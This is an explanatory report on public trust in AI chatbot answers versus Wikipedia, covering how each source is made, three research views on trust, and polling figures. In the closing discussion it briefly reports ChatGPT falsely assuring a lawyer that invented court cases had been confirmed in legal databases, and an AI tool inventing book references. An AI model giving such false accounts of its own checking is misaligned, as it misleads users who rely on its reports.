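# Public trust in AI answers and in Wikipedia, and how it affects the detection of errors

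## How the two sources are made, and what a reader can check

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and correct in public. The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation hosts it. Wikipedia went online in January 2001, and within four years it was the most popular reference site on the internet. For most of the time since, people who typed a factual question into a search engine were likely to end up reading one of its articles. Many people now get the fact from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or from the summary that Google places above some of its search results. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, writes these factual replies, which this report calls AI answers.

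Wikipedia's human page views fell by about 8 percent over some months of 2025 compared with the year before, according to Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026). The article also cites the consulting firm Kepios, which put the drop in average monthly visits between 2022 and 2025 at more than one billion. The Wikimedia Foundation and outside researchers attribute part of the decline to AI-powered search.

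AI answers and Wikipedia both contain errors. An error comes to light when someone doubts it and can check and report it. The detection delay is the time between when an error is introduced and when it is publicly discovered. Whether readers doubt an error depends on how much they trust the source, and how the source is made determines whether they can check and report it.

### How volunteers write and check an article

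Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and on most articles a change appears as soon as the editor saves it. In 2004 the ecologist Ian Ramjohn, who is from Trinidad and Tobago, noticed that the site's information about the country's government was ten years out of date and corrected it within minutes. But administrators restrict editing on some articles that attract vandals or disputes. For example, only accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits can change a "semi-protected" article.

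Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that a reliable source has already published whatever an editor adds, however sure the editor is that it is true. Quotations, contentious material about living people, and any statement that somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge need an inline citation, a footnote pointing to a source that directly supports the sentence. Whoever adds the material must provide the citation. Other editors may delete an unsourced statement, mark it with a "citation needed" tag, or ask about it on the article's public discussion page, called the talk page. If they find that a footnote's source doesn't support the sentence, they can mark the footnote with a different tag. Editors may not cite Wikipedia, or sites that copy it, as evidence for a Wikipedia article.

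Wikipedia's policy requires its text to be based on published sources, but those sources can be wrong. A statement that nobody has challenged, such as the year a bridge opened, may have no footnote.

Every saved change also adds a line to the article's edit history, which any reader can open from a tab at the top of the page. According to Wikipedia's help page on page history, each line gives the date and time of the edit, the editor's user name and a short summary by the editor, and readers can compare any two versions. Editors without an account used to appear under their IP address, but now appear under a temporary account name. Because the old versions remain available, anyone who finds damage can restore the earlier text, which is called reverting.

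Researchers writing on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia projects' public task tracker, distinguish fast from slow patrolling for vandalism. In fast patrolling, editors look through a running list of recent changes or a personal watchlist of articles they care about. In slow patrolling, an editor comes across vandalism while browsing, or while looking into a user who has made other suspicious edits, and this generally takes days. Since 2010, a program called ClueBot NG has also used machine learning to recognise crude vandalism and revert it with no human involved. But a program or a hurried patroller has little evidence to judge by when somebody replaces one plausible year with another, and repair can take anywhere from seconds to months.

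Humans still do most of the work on Wikipedia. Its About page describes them as volunteers who collaborate "with almost no assistance from artificial intelligence". That description covers how the editors work, but not everything that others paste in. Scientific American reports complaints from Wikipedians that they are struggling to keep up with a growing volume of AI-generated text.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

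*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how a model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, its training data. The model receives a stretch of that text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable.

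The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Pretraining lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if the training data give the wrong year for an event more often than the right one, a model that favours the wrong year scores better.

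Language models reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous or much-repeated ones, but most of what they generate recombines patterns from many sources. Lin describes the weights as a "lossy, biased compression" of the training data. When an answer comes from the weights alone, there is no stored page behind it for a reader to inspect.

A raw pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to make it a useful assistant. In instruction tuning, they use curated pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate outputs, and the developer turns their preferences into a reward that pushes the model toward answers that raters find more helpful, harmless or honest. Other models now give part of this feedback. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI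 described GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, as its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. All this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it can affect what the model says as well as how it says it. The training is not in itself a fact-check, because a rater who does not look up a year, for example, can only reward the answer that reads better.

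After training, the model's weights are fixed, so in ordinary use it does not learn from the people who talk to it. However, the product also gives the model other text along with the user's question, and this text varies. It includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot), which users usually do not see. It may also include earlier parts of the conversation or notes that the product has stored about the user. Some products also use retrieval, which means that they fetch web pages at the time of the question and base the answer on them. Lin cites a test in which retrieval improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 33 to 49 percent with no change to the model itself.

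The product then picks words from the model's probabilities, often partly at random, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Filters may also block or overwrite a reply. The developer of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trained some political censorship into the weights and put more of it into filters in the official app. Outsiders could tell these two layers apart because the weights are public. Lin calls the boundary "empirically opaque" for models whose weights are secret. Someone who gets an odd answer from such a model cannot tell whether it came from the training data, the raters, the system prompt, a retrieved page or a filter. An outsider might also tamper with the answer at several of these points.

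### Wikipedia as training data

Developers train language models on Wikipedia, and for older models this is documented. *Wikimedia data for AI* (2024), a review of how researchers use the encyclopedia's data, reports that most of BERT's training data came from the English edition. Google researchers introduced BERT in 2018, and many people regard it as the first modern language model. The review also found that developers of much larger models still often gave English Wikipedia heavy weight in training. Wikipedia suits this purpose because its text is fairly clean, its licence permits commercial use, and the Wikimedia Foundation has published complete copies since at least 2005.

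The public record is thinner for today's leading models. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, on a form that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Otherwise it lists broad categories such as "reference materials", along with synthetic text that earlier OpenAI models wrote. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 also names Common Crawl, and mentions "predominantly text-based reference sites". Neither company's summary names Wikipedia.

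Many developers have not published these summaries. AIAL, a research group that assesses them, counted 39 in early August and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here!*, 2026). Its overview page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives higher figures, with 80 summaries found and 46 models without one, and reports that the existing summaries contain vague and incomplete information.

Wikipedia is still very likely to be in these models' training data. Common Crawl covers the open web, including Wikipedia and its many copies. AI companies also pay for direct access. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* describes paid plans with daily snapshots of the encyclopedia and a live stream of revisions. However, outsiders cannot establish how much Wikipedia contributes to any current model. The experts interviewed for *An endangered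 species*, a study of Wikipedia's relationship with LLMs, left its exact role in training unclear.

An error in a Wikipedia article can get into an AI answer in two ways. It can enter the model's weights, if the developer copied the article while the error stood, or the chatbot can retrieve it by fetching the article to answer a question. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) concludes that if Wikipedia and its sister projects decay, the AI systems that depend on them will decay too. The Swiss branch of the Wikimedia movement commissioned the paper and has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The mechanism seems sound, though the size of its effect is unknown.

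### An invented example: one false date

In this invented example, a bridge in the town of Kelmouth opened in 1887. On 3 March somebody changes the year in the Wikipedia article to 1878, with the edit summary "fixed typo", and no patroller notices. In April an AI company copies the article into its training data, and in September it releases a model trained on that data. In October Ruth and Owen want to know when the bridge opened. Ruth reads the article, and Owen asks a chatbot that runs on the new model.

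Ruth sees the year 1878 with a footnote citing a local history. If she looks up the book, she finds 1887. If she can't get the book, she can open the edit history and see that on 3 March an account with no other edits swapped two digits. She can then restore the old year without asking anyone. If she is unsure, she can tag the sentence or raise the matter on the talk page, where any other editor can reply. Once she saves the correction, later visitors see 1887, and editors who have the article on their watchlists can see her change. The history also shows that the false date stood from March to October, so anyone can work out how long the error went undetected.

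Owen reads that the bridge opened in 1878. If the chatbot answered from its weights, there may be no footnote, and there are no earlier versions to compare. If the model gives 1878 a probability of 60 percent and 1887 a probability of 40 percent, and the product picks between them in those proportions, six users in ten get the false date, 1878. If Owen asks again, he may well get 1887, with no indication of which answer to believe.

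If Owen knows better, he can tell the chatbot. It may well apologise and give 1887 for the rest of the conversation, but the correction stays in that conversation, or at most in notes that the product keeps about him. The next user gets an answer from the same weights. Owen can also press the thumbs-down button. Anthropic, for example, says it may train its models on chats that users report this way. But the report goes to the company, and other users cannot see it, add to it, or find out what came of it. Scientific American also says that AI-generated text in general has no public edit history, and that users cannot correct an AI summary as they can a sentence on Wikipedia.

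If the chatbot retrieved the article and linked to it, Owen can follow the link and do everything Ruth can. If Ruth has already corrected the article, a chatbot that retrieves the current version will get the corrected date, 1887. Without retrieval, the model can keep producing 1878 until the company retrains or replaces it, even if volunteers fixed the page promptly.

The example favors Wikipedia in two ways. First, Ruth was suspicious, and most people who look up the age of a bridge have no reason to be. If she had believed the date, she would not have used any of the tools on the page. Second, the model might have done better than the article. If its training data had included a hundred other accounts of the bridge that gave 1887, the one bad copy could easily have made no difference to Owen's answer.

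### Four meanings of "trust"

Whether Ruth or Owen is more likely to question the date is an empirical matter. Studies of it measure at least four different things that people tend to group together as "trust".

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a source in general, as when a pollster asks Owen how much he trusts chatbots. Message credibility is how believable people rate a particular piece of text they have just read, such as the sentence about the bridge. The two can easily differ, since someone who is wary of chatbots in general may still find this sentence, with its confident tone and exact year, believable.

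Discernment is the average credibility rating of true texts minus the average rating of false ones. In another invented example, readers rate texts on a seven-point scale. When the texts look like encyclopedia articles, readers give the true ones an average of 5.2 and the false ones 3.9, so discernment is 1.3. When the same texts look like chatbot answers, the ratings are 5.7 and 4.8, so discernment is 0.9. These readers believe the chatbot more and are worse at telling its true statements from its false ones. If they rated the false chatbot answers 4.4 instead, discernment would be 1.3 for both formats, but they would still find the false texts more believable as chatbot answers. A study that reported only discernment would not show this difference, which matters for finding errors because a person who believes a false statement has no reason to report it.

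People rely on an answer when they act on it, whether or not they say they trust its source. A student may tell a pollster that he does not trust chatbots, then copy a date from one into an essay because checking is a nuisance and the essay is due. Researchers cannot detect this with a questionnaire about trust. They have to observe what people do with an answer, such as whether they open the linked source or abandon their own first guess when the chatbot contradicts it.

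## Three views of the public's trust in AI answers

Owen will question the year 1878 only if he has some doubt about the chatbot that gave it. Researchers and commentators disagree about how much doubt people like him have, and how much they ought to have. Some think the public believes AI answers too readily (the over-trust view). Others think people are already wary of chatbots, and of what they read online generally (the wariness view). Still others think AI answers are becoming reliable enough to deserve trust (the earned-trust view). These are not organised camps. For example, S. Shyam Sundar, whose work supplies much of the psychology behind the over-trust view, has also run focus groups whose members were sceptical of ChatGPT.

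### The over-trust view

The main idea behind this view is much older than ChatGPT. In *The MAIN Model* (2008), Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, argued that people online meet more information than they can evaluate, so they judge much of it by cues on the screen. These cues trigger heuristics, or rules of thumb, that let people judge quickly. One is the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine is more objective and accurate than a person. For example, readers may assume that if a computer picked a news story, nobody's politics affected the choice. Sundar cited an experiment in which people read identical online stories and rated them higher in quality when told that a computer had selected them than when told that news editors had.

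Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the idea more directly in *Machine Heuristic* (2019). They asked 160 people to find and buy a plane ticket through a chat agent, either a human or a machine, which then requested a credit card number. People were more willing to give the number to the machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, this preference was much stronger among participants who believed machines were superior, and those who didn't treated the two agents alike. So the shortcut seems to be real, but only some people take it. But the participants only reported what they intended to do, and someone may trust a machine with a card number simply because they don't expect it to tell anyone, without trusting it to get dates right.

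*Machine heuristic* (2024) made the concept more precise. Yang and Sundar surveyed 1,129 people in three rounds and produced a seven-item scale for how strongly a person holds the belief. The labels people attached to machines fell into six groups and included both flattering terms ("expert", "efficient" and "fair") and unflattering ones ("rigid" and "superfluous").

The theory doesn't fit chatbots well. Sundar predicted in 2008 that a human-like interface would weaken the machine heuristic, and a chatbot that apologises and refers to itself as "I" is very human-like. If people believe a chatbot more than an encyclopedia, the conversation itself may be the reason.

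The philosopher Paul Grice described what people take for granted in conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he held that speakers follow a cooperative principle, which includes the maxim of quality: "Try to make your contribution one that is true". Suppose a driver mentions that she is low on gas, and a passer-by replies that there is a station around the corner. He doesn't say the station is open, but she infers that he has good reason to think so, because otherwise his remark would be useless to her. He can cancel the inference by adding that he doesn't know whether it is open.

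Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, suggest that people apply the same norm to chatbots, which type out a reply to the user's question much as a person would. They also point to social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, which their participants reported more strongly for a simulated chatbot than for an encyclopedia page. If this is right, Owen takes "the bridge opened in 1878" as a remark from someone who has grounds for it. A careful person who was 60 percent sure would add "I think", but a model that gives 1878 a probability of 60 percent may produce the date without that qualification, and Owen then assumes it has grounds for the date when he shouldn't.

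Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, describe a more general reason why people accept false statements. According to what psychologists call the Spinozan model, people believe a statement as soon as they understand it. Rejecting it is a separate step that takes time and attention, so a hurried reader may never do it. But this would apply equally to errors in an encyclopedia and errors in a chatbot's answer, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them.

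Good prose might lead people to trust AI answers more. People find a message more credible when it is easier to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and simple words and large type both increase it. When Anderl and colleagues showed people the same text as an encyclopedia entry and as a chatbot answer, people found the two about equally easy to process. Fluency could therefore make chatbots more credible only where they write more smoothly than the alternative. They often do, since many Wikipedia articles were written by dozens of people.

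Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), explains why smooth prose is a worse guide to accuracy in AI answers than in human writing. Readers reasonably take style as evidence of knowledge, because someone who writes like a physicist has usually picked up some physics while learning the style. A language model, however, can learn the style without learning to be accurate.

Magnus thinks another common test, which he calls calibration, also fails for chatbots. A reader who knows part of a subject checks the source on that part and, if it does well, trusts it on the rest. This works with an ordinary source, because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. Magnus tried it on ChatGPT with a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then with a related but obscure idea, the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis". The chatbot could do well on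 the first and then go badly wrong on the second. In one exchange it named the thesis's proponents as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, getting two of the three wrong even though all three surnames are in the thesis's name. Magnus was using ChatGPT 3.5, from 2022 and 2023, so this mistake isn't good evidence of how current models perform. He also argues that a chatbot could never be an authority, because it models only discourse and not the world. That claim is much stronger, and Magnus himself discusses an experiment that gives some reason to doubt it, in which a model trained only on records of Othello games developed an internal representation of the board. His points about style and calibration don't depend on that claim, because they require only that a model's reliability varies in ways its users can't see.

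People may also prefer AI answers because they distrust text written by a crowd. Yan Huang and Sundar built eight versions of a mock health site called "Healthpedia" and showed them to about 190 people. The articles warned about either sunscreen or pasteurised milk. Some versions had editing functions and a notice that more than 45 people had written the text together, and some named a doctor as the source. Penn State's *Healthy skepticism* reports that readers distrusted the crowd-written text. Adding the doctor didn't help, although readers noticed that the site now had a gatekeeper. However, people who noticed they could edit the page themselves trusted it more. Sundar's interpretation is that people trust themselves as contributors but are reluctant to trust strangers in the same way.

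This only weakly supports the over-trust view. The researchers deliberately chose outlandish articles, so some of the distrust may have been reasonable doubt about the milk claims. Nobody in the study saw a chatbot's answer, so it can't show that people prefer one. A crowd's involvement doesn't always put readers off either. In the earlier news experiment, readers most liked the stories that other users had supposedly picked. Huang attributes this to people distinguishing a crowd that recommends a text from one that writes it. But Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found that false health claims were most believable as posts on a discussion forum, which ordinary users also write, although the username in their mock-up hinted at medical expertise.

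On Wikipedia, a "citation needed" tag or a quarrel on the talk page warns readers that somebody objects to a sentence. KMWorld's *The ChatGPT ways of knowledge* criticizes chatbots for hiding such disputes and answering as if from a "Big Book of All Knowledge". It also says they tend to give the majority's view, because majorities dominate the statistics. Chatbots often display a warning under the text box that they can make mistakes, but the same warning appears with right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help Owen decide which date to look up.

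The Wikimedia movement, the volunteers and organisations around Wikipedia and its sister projects, links these complaints to how each source works. Open Future's *Collective intelligence vs artificial intelligence* records a meeting of 20 Wikimedians, AI developers, researchers and journalists in Lausanne in November 2025. Anna Jobin, vice-president of the board of the Swiss Wikimedia association, argued there that collective work on Wikipedia produces quality and trust, and that people cannot delegate this work to machines. Open Future describes the opacity of most AI systems as the "antithesis" of Wikimedia's transparency, and worries that people are starting to see AI as a single authoritative source.

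The conclusion is unsurprising, since the Swiss association helped organise the meeting. The argument also conflates two claims. The first is that a source deserves more trust if outsiders can inspect and correct it, which is plausible, since Ruth could do much more about the false date than Owen could. The second is that readers actually give such a source more trust. Huang and Sundar's results suggest that this is at best partly true, since their readers rated a page lower because strangers could edit it. If readers reliably trusted open sources more, they would already prefer Wikipedia to an opaque chatbot, and over-trust in AI would be much less of a worry.

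### The wariness view

People sometimes avoid machines even when the machines perform better than humans. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero attribute the reluctance partly to a belief that algorithms miss context, intentions and moral considerations, which matter especially in subjects like health.

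Two seemingly opposite reactions, algorithm aversion and the machine heuristic, can exist in the same population. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), Molina and Sundar studied how users react to automated content moderation, the removal of unacceptable posts by software. Some users assumed that machines are more accurate and precise than people (a positive machine heuristic), while others assumed that machines can't make nuanced judgements (a negative one). People who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines. Fear of AI and political ideology also helped predict which heuristic a person would use. An average level of trust could therefore hide two quite different groups. The people who most distrust Wikipedia's anonymous editors may also be the most inclined to trust a chatbot, though a study of content moderation can't establish that.

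Dietvorst and his colleagues set off algorithm aversion by showing people the model's mistakes. This matters for the detection of errors because a user who gets a wrong but believable date from a chatbot doesn't know he has seen a mistake, so he has no new reason to be wary. But a user who catches a mistake may become wary of everything the chatbot produces, including the parts that are right.

Some users seem to start out wary. In Penn State's *Q&A: In ChatGPT we trust?*, Sundar and the graduate student Yongnam Jung describe a small preliminary study with focus groups. Participants used ChatGPT to look things up but were sceptical of the results, because the answers lacked the references that Google and Wikipedia provide. They liked that anyone can edit Wikipedia, reasoning that somebody will correct any mistakes. Huang and Sundar found nearly the reverse with Healthpedia. Sundar warns that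 most participants were in higher education and had heard a great deal about the failings of AI. Many chatbots now also show links, which removes the reason these participants gave for their scepticism. Even these participants said that being able to hold a human-like conversation with ChatGPT increased their trust in it.

The largest body of evidence for this view is about news rather than chatbots. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined the results of 67 papers in which a total of 194,438 participants in 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. They measured discernment, the gap between the ratings of true and false items, and what they call skepticism bias, the average error on true news minus the average error on false news.

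They illustrate the difference with two imaginary studies. In study A, people accept 50 percent of true news and 20 percent of false news. In study B, they accept 80 percent of true news and 50 percent of false news. Discernment is 30 points in both studies, but skepticism bias differs. In study A, people wrongly reject 50 percent of true news and wrongly accept 20 percent of false news, so skepticism bias is 50 − 20 = 30 points. In study B, it is 20 − 50 = −30 points, which means people lean towards believing too much.

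Real participants looked more like those in study A. Discernment was large, at 1.12 standard deviations, and skepticism bias was small but positive, at 0.32. Where Pfänder and Altay had data on individuals, about 80 percent rated true news as more accurate than false news on average, and 59 percent leaned toward skepticism. They conclude that there is more room to increase acceptance of true news than rejection of false news. If people treat AI answers the same way, the bigger problem is that they doubt correct answers, rather than that they believe wrong ones, as in the over-trust view.

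It is not clear that these findings apply to chatbots' answers. Nearly all the studies took their false items from fact-checking sites, which means somebody had already found each item suspicious enough to investigate. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Across those three, with 10,170 participants, discernment was lower and people leaned towards credulity. An unnoticed error in a chatbot's answer seems more like a fresh headline than a famous hoax. Skepticism bias was also weaker for plain headlines (about 0.23) than for headlines with a picture and an introductory line, as they appear on social media (about 0.56), and a chatbot's answer is usually plain text. Finally, the experimenters asked participants to judge accuracy, which Pfänder and Altay acknowledge may have made participants more careful than usual.

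It is also an open question whether people react to a chatbot's answer as news or as conversation, and a meta-analysis of news headlines can't settle it. Pfänder and Altay expected to find scepticism because many people distrust journalists and social media. They contrast this with ordinary conversation, where earlier research found a truth bias, a tendency to accept what one hears, perhaps because most of it is true. A chatbot's answer may draw on the same web pages that people have learned to doubt, but it arrives as a reply in a conversation.

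Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, doesn't fully agree with either side. His interview with Thoma (2026), published as *Jimmy Wales*, appeared under the headline claim, attributed to him, that AI "still can't earn trust", but his remarks are narrower. Asked about Elon Musk's view that machines can be more objective than humans, Wales replied that outsiders don't know how Musk's system produces its content, what data it learned from or what instructions it has, and that without this knowledge trust becomes "extremely difficult". His claim is about what a source must do to deserve trust and doesn't address how much trust people actually give. Wales has a stake in the comparison, but he uses AI extensively himself and thinks that on the whole it makes people more active in seeking knowledge, because they can ask follow-up questions.

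Wales's comments to Thoma about errors are better evidence that people trust AI answers too much than that they are wary of them. He thinks models do worse on obscure subjects and make mistakes that are hard to spot because they are believable. A wrong name for one of Taylor Swift's relatives could easily go unnoticed, whereas nobody would believe that she was the first person on Mars. He also described a new editor on the German Wikipedia who added references to books, with their ISBNs (standard book identification numbers). Other editors first took the faulty numbers for typing errors, then discovered that the books didn't exist. The newcomer had used an AI tool without realising that it could invent references. He believed its answer too readily, and other editors found the error because he had put it where they could check it.

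### The earned-trust view

Dan Williams, a philosopher who writes the newsletter *Conspicuous Cognition*, thinks that the spread of chatbots could leave the public better informed. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his central claim that social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that language models are a "technocratising force" that moves it back. His reasons, as summarised by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, are that a language model can apply encyclopaedic knowledge to whatever odd question a person has and respond to doubts patiently and without condescension. A century ago the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed "intelligence bureaus", in which experts would supply reliable facts to those who govern. Williams thinks language models do something similar for everyone, with advantages that human experts lack.

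Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who, Hvylya reports, regards language models as an "epistemically converging" technology, meaning that they bring people's pictures of reality closer together. Eric Levitz argues in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) that chatbots might repair a shared reality that the internet broke up. These writers mostly compare chatbots with social media, which is an easier standard for them to meet than Wikipedia, since Wikipedia also summarises published sources and aims at neutrality.

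Some experimental evidence supports this view. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) measured what people in the UK believed about criminal justice, COVID-19, immigration and climate change, then randomly assigned them to research such topics with a chatbot (Claude, GPT-4 or Mistral) or an ordinary internet search. Political knowledge rose about as much in both groups. The paper concludes that the move to AI may not increase belief in political misinformation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* presents the study as an attempt to test a fear for which there had been little evidence either way.

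The result counts against the idea that people who get political facts from chatbots end up misinformed. It doesn't show that chatbots are better than search, and the study didn't compare them with Wikipedia. The study also covered topics on which there is a lot of good material. The outcome might have been different if participants had asked about a little-known local politician, or about a subject where somebody had planted false pages.

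The case for rising trust also rests on three features of the technology. The first is that models improve. Someone who formed an opinion of chatbots in 2023 was judging much weaker systems. Companies have made it a priority to reduce invented statements, usually called hallucinations, and Slater notes in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up* that OpenAI advertises its falling hallucination rates. Slater objects that a chatbot can do harm without inventing anything. Also, if errors become rarer, users may reasonably check less, and each remaining error could then last longer. The public might still be better off, because there would be fewer errors.

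A chatbot can also draw on many sources at once. In an invented example, two dates for the Kelmouth bridge are in circulation, and each of three local histories has an 80 percent chance of giving the right one. If their authors worked independently, the majority will be right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90 percent, compared with 80 percent for a single book. But if two of them copied the date from the third, the three books together are no more reliable than one. Much of the web repeats Wikipedia or repeats itself, so a model trained on a hundred accounts of the bridge may have far fewer than a hundred independent ones. Someone who wants to mislead the model can try to exploit this by publishing the same false date in many places.

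Pooling has a drawback even when it works. According to Hvylya, Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that language models might reduce the diversity of views in society. If everyone gets the same mistaken answer, fewer people will have a different view that might prompt them to object.

The last feature is central correction. When a company fixes an answer by retraining the model or by changing a filter or the system prompt, every later user of that product can benefit. In principle, the company could correct the answer for all its users, in every language, in an afternoon. Wikipedia has no equivalent, because it exists in more than 300 languages, and an editor who corrects a date in the English edition doesn't correct it in the Greek one or on the many sites that have copied the article.

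Outsiders can't tell how much such a correction covers. Magnus observes that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that the public has ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or the company may only have adjusted it to avoid that one embarrassment. A fix might work for "When did the Kelmouth bridge open?" but not for "How old is the Kelmouth bridge?". The company also has to hear about the error and decide that it is worth fixing. The central control that lets the company correct everyone's answer at once would also let it introduce a mistake or a slant just as widely.

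Magnus also considers whether people will get used to chatbots as they did to Wikipedia, which once caused similar alarm. He argues that people came to accept Wikipedia partly because it changed its policies to make it harder to insert misinformation, not only because they lowered their standards. He doubts that anyone knows what the equivalent changes to a chatbot would be. Retrieval with visible links, which was less common when he wrote, is at least part of an answer. In the Penn State interview, Sundar argued that combining language models with search could offset the weaknesses of both, since search supplies references and the model spares users the work of sifting through results.

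### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether people trust AI answers more than crowd-edited sources. In surveys, people say they trust Wikipedia more, which fits the wariness view. In experiments, they often find false text more believable when it appears as a chatbot's answer, which fits the over-trust view. Both findings can be true, because the surveys measure how much people say they trust a source, while the experiments measure how believable they find a particular message. The believability of the message matters more for whether errors survive.

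People's assumptions about how chatbots are trained matter because trust can be reasonable and still rest on a false premise. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up each fact in a vetted database has, given that belief, a good reason not to check its answers. If many users believe something like this, or think that no human judgement has shaped the answers, that would support the over-trust view. The wariness view looks stronger if most users know that models learn from a mixed body of web text and can invent things. The question matters less for the earned-trust view, because wrong ideas about training do little harm to someone who is getting correct answers.

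Magnus expects that people often won't check a chatbot's answer elsewhere, since they consult it precisely when they want a quick answer. Wales observes that AI encourages follow-up questions, which suggests more checking, but a follow-up question to the same chatbot is a poor check. In 2023 a US judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Sundar recommends checking against a source that doesn't use a language model. If people habitually do this, errors need not last even when trust in AI answers is quite strong, but professed wariness won't help much unless it leads people to check.

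The views also differ on deliberate manipulation. Supporters of Wikipedia's model would expect it to expose a planted falsehood sooner, because the edit is public and any reader can undo it. Defenders of AI answers can reply that a falsehood planted in one place may never reach the answer if better sources outweigh it, and that a company can remove it for all its users once it knows. These claims are partly about different things, since a source might resist most attempts at manipulation yet be slow to reveal those that succeed, or be easy to vandalise but quick to recover. A fair comparison therefore needs to measure, for each source, how often planted falsehoods get through and how long the successful ones last before somebody discovers them in public.

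## What people say they trust

In Britain, people say they trust Wikipedia much more than chatbots. The polling company YouGov asked Britons to rate their trust in various "sources of factual information" from 0 to 10. Only 14 percent gave AI chatbots 6 or more, compared with 41 percent for Wikipedia. Academic journals got the highest share, at 60 percent, followed by TV news at 46 percent, while tabloid newspapers got 13 percent, about the same as chatbots. Workplace Journal's *Most Brits who use AI do not trust chatbots for work information* reported the results in July 2025, so respondents were judging much weaker models than today's.

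People who used AI to look up facts every day felt differently. Of these, 43 percent gave chatbots 6 or more, and the same share gave that score to broadsheet newspapers and to news podcasts. These figures don't show that daily users prefer chatbots to Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's 41 percent comes from the whole public. YouGov's article doesn't give the daily users' ratings of Wikipedia, and these users may well think more of encyclopedias than the average person does. The daily users made up only 7 to 10 percent of the public, since about 62 percent of Britons used AI at all and 11 to 16 percent of those used it daily for facts.

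YouGov's figure for trust in chatbots among AI users doesn't fit with its other figures. The article reports that 14 percent of people who ever use AI trust chatbots, the same as in the public as a whole, but only 3 percent of those who have never used it do. If 38 percent of the public never use AI and 3 percent of them trust chatbots, about 21 percent of users would have to trust chatbots for the overall figure to reach 14 percent. The figure for users therefore isn't safe to rely on, although this discrepancy can't explain the large gap between chatbots and Wikipedia.

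*A new future of information retrieval?* (Hoem and Ervik, 2025), a survey experiment at the Norwegian School of Economics, found a much smaller gap. It measured trust in ChatGPT, Google and Wikipedia on three traditional components (ability, benevolence and integrity) and three better suited to technology (functionality, helpfulness and reliability). Respondents rated ChatGPT more helpful than Wikipedia but about the same on the other five components. They rated Google higher than ChatGPT on functionality and reliability.

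This result contradicts YouGov's less than it seems to. In questionnaires of this kind, "reliability" usually means that a tool works properly every time, and a chatbot can do that while getting dates wrong. YouGov asked about factual information, which is more relevant to catching errors.

Hoem and Ervik also tested a warning, which told respondents that ChatGPT's own site says the chatbot may give incorrect information. The warning made no measurable difference to their trust. Respondents may have already known this, or they may have found the warning too general to use. The published summary gives no sample size, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

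### Trust in AI answers on their own

No 2026 poll appears to have repeated YouGov's direct comparison. The newer polls ask about AI but not Wikipedia, and at first sight their results differ widely, even within the United States. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that only 9 percent of 1,036 American adults were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual. A few months earlier, 47 percent of 1,099 adult citizens had told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to "provide accurate information". Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, which draws on a survey of 5,153 adults, reports that 53 percent of those who have seen AI search summaries have at least some trust in them.

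The figures differ mostly because the pollsters count different answers as trust. AP-NORC's 9 percent excludes middling answers, while the other two figures include them. When the answers are split into three levels, the polls look similar.

| Poll | Who answered | High trust | Middling trust | Little or no trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | US adults, July to August 2026 | 9% | about 42% | 49% |
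| YouGov | US adult citizens, March to April 2026 | 10% | 37% | 45% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults who have seen AI search summaries, August 2025 | 6% | 47% | 46% |

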